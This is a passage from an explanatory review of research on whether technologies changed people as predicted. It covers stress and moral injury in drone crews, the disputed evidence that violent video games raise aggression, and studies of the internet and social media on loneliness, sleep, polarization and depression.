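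The smaller studies mostly found stress without PTSD. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, questioned 41 operators at one Israeli air base and found no sign of clinical PTSD, although only about 30 completed the questionnaires that measured it. Wood, Chappelle and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, used both clinical interviews and questionnaires with American crews. According to Gal and colleagues, that study found no current case of PTSD caused by remote warfare, but did find raised levels of distress, depression and anxiety.

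### Why a low PTSD rate does not rule out numbness

The low rate of diagnosis has at least three possible explanations, and only one of them supports the expectation that drone crews become numb. Nelson and colleagues consider it plausible that remote experiences lose their emotional impact with repetition, and that this explains the lower rate. They also suggest that the Army may select resilient people for the job, or that operators may play down their symptoms to keep working.

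The belief that distance protects drone pilots could itself hide their symptoms. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers (2024), in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?*, interviewed 11 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel, including scholars, a therapist and military personnel. The interviewees thought that drone pilots do develop mental health problems, and that the military is more likely to stigmatize these problems because the pilots are so far from the battlefield. This is closer to expert opinion than to measurement, because the interviewees were few and chosen for their knowledge of the work. If they are right, pilots whose colleagues see the job as a video game will be slower to ask for help.

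A PTSD diagnosis also misses some of the distress that matters most here. The definition that Chappelle and colleagues used requires that a person responded to a traumatic event with intense fear, helplessness or horror, and had symptoms for more than a month. Drone crews in the United States have less to fear because they are in no danger from the people they watch, but they can still feel guilt. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs, and a person can have it without PTSD.

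Numbness can even count toward a PTSD diagnosis, because the symptoms include a restricted range of emotion and a feeling of detachment from others. A sensor operator who had stopped feeling much after a bad strike would score higher on a PTSD questionnaire. This general numbness is different from indifference to the people on the screen, and a person could have either without the other.

The same person can also experience numbness and trauma at different times. One crew member told Campo about feeling proud and excited after a strike, but the feeling wore off within a couple of days, and the crew member would now prefer not to strike again. A questionnaire given that evening might have supported the opposite prediction from one given a month later.

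### How crews react to killing

Campo, an Air Force officer who had flown F-16s and drones, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators from 13 squadrons, all of whom had killed in drone strikes. Nearly three-quarters recalled an emotional response to their first strike, and about a third recalled a negative one. Almost a quarter had felt both good and bad about the same strike, most often because they had taken a life to protect soldiers on the ground.

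One drone crew member went home after seeing the body on the screen and could not talk to his wife. Four days later he began thinking about the dead man's child growing up without a father, and after about two weeks he broke down and sought help.

Ninety-four percent of the crew members had some psychological response to their first kill, a broad measure that covers changes in emotion, thinking and social life and includes pride. Eighty-four percent described themselves as mentally engaged in combat. Of the about 18 people who did not, all but one still reported a response to their first strike.

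Every interviewee also rejected the comparison with a video game. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the crews knew about the accusation, resented it ("I hate that comparison"), and were answering a fellow officer. Someone who had come to treat strikes as a game would have had good reason not to say so. The interviews also took place in serving squadrons, so they missed people who had left the Air Force because of the work.

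Campo has a good explanation for why outsiders find the comparison natural. Most of them know drone strikes from internet videos that last five to thirty seconds, sometimes set to music, without the radio traffic or the hours of preparation. An F-16 pilot with several combat deployments had seen only such videos before sitting in on a Reaper training mission. When the friendly troops in the exercise came under fire, the pilot's heart rate rose, and the pilot later called the experience "a lot like being in the F-16". This looks like focalism again, since people imagining the job think of the explosion and forget the rest of the shift.

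Ukrainian operators offer a different test because they work through screens but are in danger themselves. Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* is based on interviews with 39 veterans of drone units, conducted between March and May 2026. All had served in a combat zone, and 12 had no combat experience before working with drones. Screens generally did not make the war seem unreal to them, partly because they were in constant contact with commanders and other units. One veteran described flying out over familiar houses and rivers as though on wings, and added, "You don't feel like it's a computer game. Well, at least I don't."

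Most of these operators did not find strikes traumatic. They saw them as effective and as a way to save their comrades' lives, although the satisfaction could fade over many missions. Reconnaissance could be mentally harder, because operators who can only watch may feel helpless when the soldiers they support get into trouble. In an essay on American crews, Blair and House similarly distinguish between going through something and watching someone you care about go through it. Some of the Ukrainian veterans did show signs of moral injury, because taking a life had conflicted with their basic beliefs.

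Some had also treated combat as a game, the kind of detachment Alston feared. But they used it as a defense, along with making the work routine, dehumanizing the enemy, and taking comfort in their distance from the victims. Critics of drones expected the screen to create detachment that would make killing easy. In these accounts, the work was hard to bear, and detachment was one way of getting through it. The two explanations are difficult to separate, since a person who detaches to cope with one strike may find the next one easier.

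Repetition could numb people too. A writer in Diplomatic Courier argues that drone operators, like anyone else, can come to see almost any situation as normal. If this were the only effect of experience, experienced operators should be less distressed than new ones. Gal and colleagues found the reverse in their small Israeli sample, where operators with more than three years in the job averaged 5.7 on a depression questionnaire and the rest averaged 2.6. Both averages fall within the normal range, and the difference may be due to burnout more than to watching combat, since the pressure of the job in Israel grows with seniority. Either way, the scores give no sign that the operators were growing numb.

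### Whether distance changes the decision to fire

Almost all of this evidence concerns crews' feelings or medical diagnoses, but the prediction of numbness also includes a claim about how crews behave. Their behavior can't be inferred from their feelings alone, because a crew could feel terrible and still fire too readily, or feel nothing and follow the rules exactly.

About 4 percent of Campo's interviewees had taken steps to avoid killing, and half of them had hidden this from colleagues and superiors. Twenty-two interviewees described being ordered to strike when something did not feel right, and asking questions until they could recommend or demand a different course. All 22 believed that striking immediately would almost certainly have harmed civilians or done other unintended damage.

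The Conversation's *Killing with drones is not easy* describes a similar moment in a British crew. They had legal clearance to kill a Taliban fighter and were about to fire when the sensor operator glimpsed what might have been another person. The pilot had seen nothing, and the crew began to argue, although their rules allowed them to fire.

These cases show that crews can hesitate even from thousands of miles away. They can't show that distance has no effect, because nobody asked a matching group of pilots in manned aircraft how often they had held back. The interviewees were also describing times they had behaved well, and crews who fired too soon may not know it or may not want to talk about it.

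The closest experiment on whether distance makes killing easier involved insects. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and several colleagues led people to believe they were killing ladybugs, and those who did this over a video link tried to kill more than those in the same room as the insects. This supports the idea that distance itself can weaken restraint. But unlike drone crews, the participants had no orders, no comrades to protect and no lawyers to consult, and most people care much less about ladybugs than about other people. The result makes an effect on drone crews more plausible but doesn't show how large it would be.

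Distance could also lead to more killing without numbing crews. Gregory (2012), in *From a View to a Kill*, argues that the problem with Air Force drones in Afghanistan may be how close crews feel to their own troops, because the video feeds keep those troops constantly in view. Campo's interviews fit this account, since crews had the highest rates of emotional response when friendly soldiers were in danger, even though they had never met those soldiers. A crew that feels strongly for the soldiers it is protecting might be quicker to see a stranger nearby as a threat. If so, training crews to feel more would not help much.

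None of the studies of drone crews tests either possibility. Comparing civilian deaths from drone strikes and manned aircraft strikes would not settle this, because commanders give the two kinds of aircraft different missions. A better test would randomly assign pilots to a simulated remote station or cockpit and show them the same ambiguous targets. It could also vary how much of the victim the screen shows, to separate the effect of Cummings's moral buffer from that of distance itself. The US defense bill for fiscal year 2026 called for a study of drone operators, but another survey of their mental health would not answer this question.

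### How the two predictions did

If the prediction of numbness meant that killing through a screen leaves most people indifferent, it was wrong. Calhoun's stronger claim, that crews have no feelings at all for their victims, was further off, since nearly everyone in Campo's study had reacted in some way. Campo accepts that crews may still react less strongly than other combatants do, but says that the data to compare them do not exist.

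The forecasters also worried about the wrong people. Royakkers and van Est were thinking of young operators who had grown up with games, but Campo's interviewees played for an average of 2.4 hours a week, and about half played at all, much like American adults in general. Whether violent games harden players is a separate question. Former fighter and bomber pilots reported negative emotions least often, after 10 percent of first kills. The figure was 37 percent for crew members who had come straight to drones, without flying manned aircraft or deploying first, and 44 percent for pilots who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. All of them had killed through the same kind of screen, so the screen can't explain a fourfold gap. Preparation might, because crew members who felt unready to kill were more likely to react badly.

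The prediction of trauma was more accurate about the direction of the effect than the prediction of numbness. Drone pilots may have somewhat more mental health problems than pilots of manned aircraft, though the two analyses of Air Force records disagree about whether the difference remains after adjusting for other factors. The effect is much smaller than press reports implied, and the claim that drone crews had more PTSD than troops in the combat zone looks wrong. The forecasts also focused on pilots, but PTSD was most clearly elevated among sensor operators and intelligence coordinators.

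The idea that crews break down because they watch their victims closely has only partial support. Crews in Chappelle and colleagues' surveys blamed their stress mainly on long hours, rotating shifts, extra duties and too few staff. British drone pilots also named shift work among their greatest sources of stress. Campo found that crews who had tracked a target for a long time before killing did not react noticeably differently from those who had not, and that high-definition video made no difference. Harm to civilians, or a near miss, did produce strong reactions.

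There is better evidence for an effect of isolation. Crew members whose squadrons did not usually socialize after a mission were more than three times as likely to report a negative response to their first strike. Squadrons with low morale may also socialize less, so morale rather than socializing may explain the difference.

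## Practice and aggression in violent video games

Critics who feared a "PlayStation mentality" in drone crews assumed that games harden the people who play them. Six American associations of doctors and psychologists had already predicted the same for children when they signed the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Joint Statement on the Impact of Entertainment Violence on Children* (2000). They wrote that well over 1,000 studies "point overwhelmingly to a causal connection" between violent media and aggression in some children. They had less research on video games, but said preliminary studies suggested that games might do significantly more harm than television, films or music.

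Four years later the psychologist Craig Anderson, a leading researcher among those who see harm, went further. In *An update on the effects of playing violent video games* (2004), he declared that scientists had settled whether violent media affect people, and that their argument about it "should have been over by 1975". The article begins with a list of school shootings by avid players, though Anderson adds that such anecdotes are no basis for policy. They have the same flaw as Wertham's comic-book cases, since most teenage boys play such games. In a 2018 British survey, 68 percent of boys aged 14 and 15 had played at least one in the past month.

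### From rehearsal to violence

In a violent game, a player spots a threat, chooses an attack and collects a reward, many times an hour. People who predict harm think this rehearsal teaches scripts, or ready-made responses to conflict, so that aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily outside the game. In their view, the player also begins to see ambiguous acts, such as a shove in a school corridor, as deliberate, a habit psychologists call hostile attribution bias. They also expect the player to become less distressed by seeing people get hurt (desensitization), and so to have less reason to hold back or to help a victim. They predict that all this will lead to more aggression in everyday life and, in the strongest version of the prediction, more violent crime.

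*Gentile, father explore how violent video games are exemplary aggression teachers*, from Iowa State University, describes research by psychologist Douglas Gentile and his father that supports part of this chain. Students who played several violent games developed a stronger hostile attribution bias and behaved more aggressively than they had before. The Gentiles argued that games teach well whether or not their designers intend a lesson.

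Someone can accept that and still doubt the later steps. A player who has spent 1,000 hours shooting may have learned mainly when to shoot in that game. It also matters how long any change lasts. For a few minutes after play, violent images may just be on the player's mind, an effect psychologists call priming. The public worries about a change of character over months or years, which most experiments cannot detect.

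### What the laboratory measures

In a typical experiment, students play either a violent or a nonviolent game and then do a task that gives them a chance to be aggressive. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, looked at the experiments in two major reviews and found that play lasted from four minutes to two hours, with a median of 15 minutes. Gelman (2018) points out that one experiment with "long-term" in its title lasted three days, with a new session each day.

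The most common task for measuring aggression is a reaction-time contest. Participants believe they are racing a stranger to press a button, and the winner decides how loud and how long a blast of noise the loser will hear. In another task, they decide how much hot sauce to serve someone they have been told dislikes spicy food. Word completion tasks measure aggressive thoughts. A participant might complete K I _ _ as "kill" or "kiss", and researchers count the violent answers.

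These tasks are very different from real violence. The experimenter offers the noise blast as a normal part of the contest, the victim is a stranger who cannot be badly hurt, and nobody gets into trouble. Choosing a louder blast may show that a person is briefly more irritable or competitive, but it doesn't show that they would hit anyone.

Another problem with the noise task is that researchers can score it by the loudness of the first blast, the average length of all the blasts, or some mixture. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) report in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* that more than 125 papers have used the task and scored it in more than 155 ways. Researchers preregistered almost none of this work, so readers can't tell which of them chose their scoring method after seeing the results.

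It is also hard to find two games that differ only in violence. A shooter may be faster, harder or more frustrating than a puzzle game, and any of these differences could make people irritable. Researchers often have players rate the games beforehand and treat the games as matched if the ratings do not differ significantly. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues object in *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* that failing to detect a difference does not show that none exists. They make the same objection to critics who take a nonsignificant result as proof that violent games are harmless.

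One way around the problem is to vary violence and difficulty separately. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019) did this in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio* and found that neither made players more aggressive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*, the researchers wondered whether such experiments can help find the causes of aggression.

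### The argument over missing studies

Anderson combined 32 samples, with 5,240 people, and found an average correlation of 0.20 between violent games and aggressive behavior. In the samples he judged to have the best methods, the correlation was 0.26. He noted that this was larger than the correlation between passive smoking at work and lung cancer. The comparison is misleading because lung cancer is rare, and even a strong cause of a rare disease has a tiny correlation with it.

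He and his colleagues then published a much larger meta-analysis, *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010). It concluded that violent games are "a causal risk factor" for aggression and reduced empathy, and found little sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave others unpublished. For aggressive behavior, the best studies covered 21,681 people in 79 samples, according to Anderson's slides. There was less evidence on desensitization and low empathy, with 15 samples.

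Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder reanalyzed the same data in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (2017). A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if its effect looks large. If small experiments with weak results go unpublished, the published small experiments will show bigger effects than the large ones do. Hilgard's team found this pattern in the experiments on aggressive behavior. Anderson's group had estimated the short-term effect at *r* = 0.21, and the reanalysis put it at 0.15 at most and possibly as low as 0.02.

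Hilgard (2017) explains that the bias was worst among the experiments that Anderson's group had rated best, because the group's quality filter removed nearly all the nonsignificant results. So the larger effects in "better" studies, which Anderson had taken as a reason for more alarm, may have come from the filter. Four out of five of the best-rated experiments also had fewer than 140 people, about the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.21. The same chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, one of Hilgard's corrected estimates, would require 960 people.

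Anderson and two colleagues replied that selective publishing seemed to have distorted the record, but only modestly. Hilgard thinks some of their corrections are too weak to remove the bias. The two sides now agree that the original estimate was too high, but disagree about whether the true effect is moderate or almost zero. Hilgard did not challenge the surveys, which show that people who play violent games are somewhat more aggressive, though aggressive people may also prefer violent games.

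### Two months of Grand Theft Auto

Kühn and colleagues tested the public worry about violent games in a randomized trial of 90 adults who had played few or no video games in the previous six months. They assigned participants to play Grand Theft Auto V (which rewards players for violence), The Sims 3 (a peaceful game about running a household), or no game. The two gaming groups played for about 33 hours over eight weeks. The researchers tested all participants before and after the eight weeks, and again two months later, on 52 measures that included aggression, moral disengagement, empathy, impulsiveness, depression and anxiety.

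This produced 208 statistical tests, of which about ten should have come out significant by chance. Eight did, and only three of those pointed toward harm. None survived correction for the number of tests. In one of the eight, the Grand Theft Auto players' score for violent word completions rose from 0.11 to 0.19 by the final session, while the Sims players' score barely moved, from 0.15 to 0.16. This is weak evidence that practice in the game increased aggression, because the score also rose among people who had played nothing, from 0.12 to 0.18.

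The trial is evidence against large effects on adults, but weaker evidence about small ones, because 13 of the 90 participants dropped out between the first two sessions, leaving only 25 Grand Theft Auto players and 24 Sims players. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, the margin of error is more than half a standard deviation either way. Taking into account scores from before the trial narrows the margin, but not enough to rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

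The dose was also low, at 33 hours. The British teenagers in Przybylski and Weinstein's survey played violent games for about two hours on a typical day, so they would reach that total in less than three weeks. And the trial excluded people with psychological problems, who are among those parents and teachers worry about most.

The lack of change in depression or anxiety is consistent with the Japanese console lotteries, in which winners reported slightly less distress than losers. The lotteries are better evidence on gaming and well-being because they cover thousands of people, but they can't isolate the effects of violent games because people play all kinds of games on a console.

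### Teenagers outside the laboratory

Przybylski and Weinstein tested the prediction in a Registered Report that surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and a parent or other carer of each. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month, and a coder who did not know the study's purpose looked up each game's official European rating for violence. Carers rated the teenagers' behavior over the same month, including whether the teenager "often fights with other children or bullies them".

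Asking carers avoids a known problem with surveys of teenagers, which is that some exaggerate everything for fun. If the same teenagers claim to play all night and to have had dozens of sexual partners, a naive analyst will blame the games. Przybylski and Weinstein suggest that one could "prove" in this way that a 2004 Spider-Man game causes promiscuity.

Earlier surveys had suggested a correlation of about 0.21 between violent games and aggression. The new estimate was 0.01, with a margin of error from −0.08 to 0.10. The team also found no threshold beyond which heavy play was associated with more aggression.

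The analysis may have underestimated the effect, though, because it adjusted for the teenagers' own ratings of their anger, hostility and physical and verbal aggression. If violent games make teenagers angrier, and anger leads to fights, then holding anger constant hides part of the effect. Without adjustments the correlation was 0.08. That figure is also biased, because boys both play more violent games and get into more trouble, so the true effect in this sample may lie between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

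Carers reported worse behaviour in teenagers who agreed that they "spend a lot of time playing video games" (*r* = 0.25). Przybylski and Weinstein had included the statement only to check their measure of play, and they admit that without a published plan they could have written a paper about this correlation.

A survey taken at a single time also cannot show whether aggression follows play. Two meta-analyses, one from each side of the debate, have combined studies that tracked young people over time.

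In *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (2018), Prescott, Sargent and Hull combined 24 studies of more than 17,000 people. The studies lasted from three months to four years, and their participants' average ages ranged from 9 to 19. Playing violent games predicted later physical aggression even after controlling for earlier aggression. The coefficient, which can be read much like a correlation, was about 0.11, and it fell to 0.08 after controlling for every other factor the studies had measured. Hull said in Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018) that the association was now clear.

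In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth*, the skeptics Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) added newer studies and some that Prescott's team had missed, and found an association of 0.059 across 28 samples. The two camps differ by about 0.02 in their estimates and disagree mostly about what such a small association means. Drummond and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support the prediction, because flawed measurement alone can produce correlations of that size.

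In the ten studies of violent video games and aggression that followed the most good practices, such as independent ratings of the games, the average effect was 0.012. In the five that used a clinically validated measure of aggression, it was −0.005. Studies whose literature reviews cited no conflicting evidence reported effects more than three times as large as the rest (0.114 against 0.032), which suggests that researchers' expectations affected the results.

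Anderson had found the opposite, with better studies showing larger effects, but he and Drummond and colleagues judged quality differently. His criteria mostly concerned whether the games and outcomes suited the hypothesis, such as whether the violent game was really violent. Drummond and colleagues mostly checked whether researchers could have adjusted the measurements to get a preferred result. Both kinds of criteria matter. A clinical questionnaire may miss mild changes, such as more shouting at a brother, that a looser one would pick up.

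### Small effects and millions of players

People who still see harm reasonably reply that a tiny average effect can matter if enough people play. Anderson argued in 2004 that the harm to society depends on the number of players and their hours as well as the size of the effect. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, a later study from the same side of the debate, acknowledges that the typical effect "is not large" and gives this as the reason some experiments miss it.

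The arithmetic supports the reply if Drummond's figure of 0.06 is entirely causal, meaning that playing raises aggression by about 0.12 standard deviations. If aggression follows a bell curve, 2.3 percent of nonplayers score more than two standard deviations above the average, and 3.0 percent of players would. That is about 7,000 extra highly aggressive people for every million players, which is too many to dismiss. The number drops to about 1,300 if the true figure is the 0.012 from the more careful studies, and to zero if the association comes from measurement error.

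So the reply depends on whether the effect is real, and the size of the population doesn't show this. It also depends on whether the effect grows with years of play. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies that followed people for longer, although Prescott's team had seen some signs of the reverse.

Aggression questionnaires don't measure violent crime, even when 7,000 people score high on them. Measuring crime would require other data, such as crime rates before and after the release of a very popular violent game. A rise would be hard to explain away, but a fall would be ambiguous, because young men playing at home are not out getting into fights, even if the game makes them more aggressive. For now, a committee of the American Psychological Association's media psychology division (Division 46) judges that violent games have "minimal impact on violence in society".

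### The Association and the Supreme Court

The Association as a whole has moved more slowly. *APA Calls For Less Violence In Video Games* (Carless, 2005) reported that the Association's 2005 resolution stated that "exposure to violence in video games increases aggressive thoughts, aggressive behavior," among other effects. The resolution also asked companies to reduce the violence in games for children.

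The psychologist Elizabeth Carll (2006) presented its other recommendations to a Senate hearing. One was for games to show the consequences of violence, since seeing pain and suffering can inhibit aggression. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of desensitization, which implies that showing players more suffering will eventually make them care less.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. The majority treated games as constitutionally protected speech, so California needed strong evidence of harm. The Court found the evidence insufficient, as Przybylski and Weinstein note. Justice Stephen Breyer quoted the joint statement of 2000 in his dissent.

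The Association replaced its resolution in 2015, after a task force had reviewed the newer research. Duncan (2015), in *American Psychological Association affirms link between violent games and aggression*, describes the position it reached. Violent games were one risk factor for aggression among many, but there was too little research to link them to criminal violence. More than 200 academics had signed an open letter criticizing the work, according to Kleinman (2015), in *Do video games make people violent?*

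The task force's meta-analysis was hard to reproduce in a 2020 re-examination in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, because some of the included studies seemed to have no relevant data and many available studies were missing. The re-examination found that violent games had a negligible relationship with aggressive behavior and a stronger one with desensitization, though weak methods seemed to have inflated the figures.

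The Association revised its wording that year. According to Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*, the new wording still described "a small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes "such as yelling and pushing". But the Association's president said that blaming violence on games was "not scientifically sound" and distracted from better predictors, such as a history of violence. By then, GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported, politicians and journalists had been citing the 2015 resolution as evidence that games cause mass shootings, which it had never claimed. *Why We Need to Return to the Question* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says such statements confuse the public and calls for researchers to take up the question again.

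### Mild aggression and violent crime

For mild aggression, the prediction may have been right about the direction of the effect, but it was wrong about the size. Most of the pooled estimates are above zero, but they shrink as the methods get stricter, and in the most careful studies the effect can't be distinguished from zero. Anderson's best estimate in 2004 was 0.26, while studies that follow young people over time now support 0.08 at most. A parent watching one child would not notice an effect that small.

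The forecasters were most worried about children, but the studies provide little evidence that children are more affected. Anderson himself saw a hint that the effect was slightly larger in adults, though he warned that experimenters use less violent games with younger children. His 2010 meta-analysis found no difference between the sexes, and Drummond and colleagues found none by age. Prescott's team found the largest effect among white participants and no significant effect among Hispanic ones. Drummond and colleagues attribute this to the stricter measures of aggression used in most studies of Latinos. Perhaps some vulnerable group does react strongly, but nobody has identified it, and it is unlikely to be large because the average effects are so close to zero.

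The idea that rehearsing violence in games makes players aggressive has not held up well. If practice were the cause, longer exposure should have a larger effect, but neither the two-month trial nor the studies that followed players for years show that. When players do become irritable, losing or struggling with the controls is a plausible cause, and a difficult puzzle could have the same effect. Desensitization has somewhat better support, since even the skeptical re-examination found a relationship. But Kühn's players showed no drop in empathy, and caring less about violent pictures after seeing many is different from caring less about an injured person.

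No good evidence supports the prediction that violent games cause violent crime. The laboratory tasks do not measure violence, the questionnaires mostly record arguments and scuffles, and the Association that once warned Congress now rejects the link. Games may still have a rare effect on a few people who are already dangerous, which studies of this size could not detect. But the claim that made the prediction famous, that games were turning ordinary children into killers, would require a far larger effect than any of these studies found.

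## Lost time and social comparison on the internet and social media

People worried about what players of violent games were practicing, but they worry more about what internet and social media users stop doing, such as sleeping and seeing friends. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that phones and social media crowd out things children need, invite constant comparison with others, and have made a generation more anxious and depressed, especially girls. Others expected the internet to make people happier by making it easier to keep in touch. Researchers first tested both predictions before social media existed.

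### The home internet

In 1995, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began giving Pittsburgh families computers and free internet access. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, everyone involved presumably expected a glowing report. In *Internet paradox* (1998), the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Heavier users talked less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate.

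The team suggested that online contact had replaced closer contact offline, an idea known as the displacement hypothesis. According to a reference work from ABC-CLIO, they found that people felt closer to someone after spending more time with them in person, but not after spending more time emailing them. The New York Times put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace".

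Every family in the study received a computer, so Kraut's team could compare heavy users with light users but not with families who stayed offline. Critics also noted that many of the families were recruited through high school journalism classes and community boards. People in these groups start with unusually wide social circles, which tend to shrink when a teenager graduates or an adult leaves the board.

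Three years later, the team went back to 208 people from the original study. *Internet Paradox Revisited* reported that the harm had mostly faded, although *The Impact of Internet use* notes that heavier users still reported more stress. The team also followed 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998 or 1999. In this group, internet use was generally associated with more communication, more social involvement and better well-being. Extraverts and people with plenty of support gained most, while introverts and people with little support did worse. The team called this a "rich get richer" pattern.

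The harm may have faded because the families learned to use the internet better, or because the internet had changed. Far more of their friends and relatives were online by 1998, so it had become a better way to keep up with people they already knew. Either way, the first result could have been accurate for newcomers in 1995 but wrong for almost everyone since. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) described the original effects as "small but reliable".

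*In defense of the internet* tested the hopeful prediction by having students hold five online chats with an anonymous partner. Their loneliness and depression fell, but the experiment had no comparison group, so both might have fallen without the chats.

### Time away from sleep and friends

Whether phone use displaces other activities depends on what people would otherwise have done with the time, although displacement sounds almost certain because an hour spent on a phone is an hour not spent on something else. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61 percent asked for less than $102, and the researchers randomly assigned them either to quit for $102 or to keep using it.

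Quitting freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People who quit reported spending less time online in general and more time with friends and family, as the displacement hypothesis predicts. They also reported watching more television alone.

People are not very good at reporting how they spend their time, though. A month after the experiment, those who had quit reported using the Facebook app 23 percent less than the others did. Among iPhone users who looked up their usage in their phone's settings, the gap was only 8 percent, which could be due to chance.

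Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use directly in the larger experiment before the 2020 election. People who quit Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who quit Instagram spent all of it that way. Facebook quitters may have gained some time offline, but social media seems to compete mainly with other phone use, at least among adults over a few weeks.

The evidence that social media cuts into sleep is stronger. Davis and Goldfield (2024) randomly assigned 220 distressed young people either to limit social media on their phones to an hour a day or to use it as usual (cited in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, from Haidt's newsletter After Babel). After three weeks, the group with the limit had gained more sleep and was less depressed and anxious than the other group. Because the participants were already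 distressed, the result may not apply to teenagers in general.

The timing of use probably matters too, since putting the phone away at lunchtime does not lengthen a night's sleep. In 2026 the British government had 13- to 17-year-olds try a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or no social media apps at all. The curfew was the easiest to keep and brought the most consistent reports of better sleep, according to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, which presents the pilots as evidence of measurable health benefits. But the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes the study as small, based on families' own reports, and not designed to establish cause and effect.

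### Comparison with other people's lives

Social comparison is the habit of judging oneself against others. People mostly post their good moments, so the intuitive prediction is that users will compare their ordinary days with other people's best ones and feel worse. If so, social media should harm people who only scroll more than people who use it to talk to friends.

As planned, Allcott and colleagues split participants in the 2018 experiment into two groups by how much of their Facebook time they spent browsing rather than interacting with people they cared about. Quitting Facebook helped both groups about equally. This fits the finding in an earlier section that many Dutch adolescents felt better after passive use.

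Facebook's spread across American colleges provides more evidence that social comparison contributes to harm. Braghieri and colleagues found larger harms among students likely to compare themselves unfavorably with their classmates, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although their own drinking barely changed, as one would expect if they were seeing a selective picture of other people's social lives. This evidence is indirect because the national health survey it relies on did not cover whom students compared themselves with.

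The 2020 Instagram result may also reflect social comparison. If the gain among young women holds up, using Instagram must have been worse for them in some way than using the apps that replaced it. Comparing their looks with other people's photographs is an obvious possible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Filter bubbles

A social media feed also selects which opinions people see. The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for what happens when software learns what people like and shows them more of it. Many commentators predicted that users would stop seeing opposing views and that politics would become more polarized as a result.

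The 2018 experiment seemed to support them. People who quit Facebook scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarization. Their policy views became less extreme, but their dislike of the other party did not reliably fall. They also scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on news knowledge. The 2020 experiment was far larger, and in a separate paper on its political results, the same team estimated that quitting either platform had an effect on polarization close to zero.

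Quitting a platform removes everything on it, so it is a crude way to test the effects of the bubble. Other experiments in the same partnership between Meta and outside academics changed only the feed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for a random group in a study of 23,377 users. The group saw more posts from the other side and less uncivil language, but after three months none of eight measures of political attitudes had changed detectably. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People spent much less time on the platforms but did not become significantly less polarized.

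The forecasters were partly right about what people see, since like-minded sources supplied about half of the median user's feed. But they wrongly assumed that changing the feed would change the user, at least within three months. Adults who have followed politics for decades may have settled views, and an experiment this short cannot show how a feed affects someone who grows up with it. Meta's involvement is not a good reason to dismiss the results, because the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

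### The link with depression

Much of the dispute about depression starts from surveys. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed data on 355,358 adolescents from three large American and British surveys. Results can vary widely depending on how researchers measure well-being and technology use and which other factors they adjust for, so the paper compared the results of thousands of reasonable analyses. Technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Its negative association with well-being was weaker than that of wearing glasses and only slightly stronger than that of regularly eating potatoes.

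The comparison with potatoes made the finding famous, but it makes the effect sound smaller than it is. Explaining 0.4 percent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, or a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations, which is still small. Combining social media with television and games, and boys with girls, may also have hidden a stronger association. When Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalyzed the surveys for girls' social media use alone, they found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

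Some of that association must come from unhappy people using social media more. Allcott and colleagues could estimate how much in the 2018 experiment because they had both correlational and experimental evidence for the same people. Before the experiment, heavier Facebook users had lower well-being, by about 0.23 standard deviations for a difference in use equal to the time that quitting saved. Quitting improved well-being by only 0.09. If the same ratio held for the girls in the surveys, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 would imply a true effect of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. The gain for young women who quit Instagram, 0.111, is in that range. This rough calculation combines different platforms and ages, but it shows how both sides could be describing the same data.

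| Evidence | People | Improvement from less social media (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | About 1,700 adults | 0.09 |
| Quitting Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | 19,857 adults | 0.06 |
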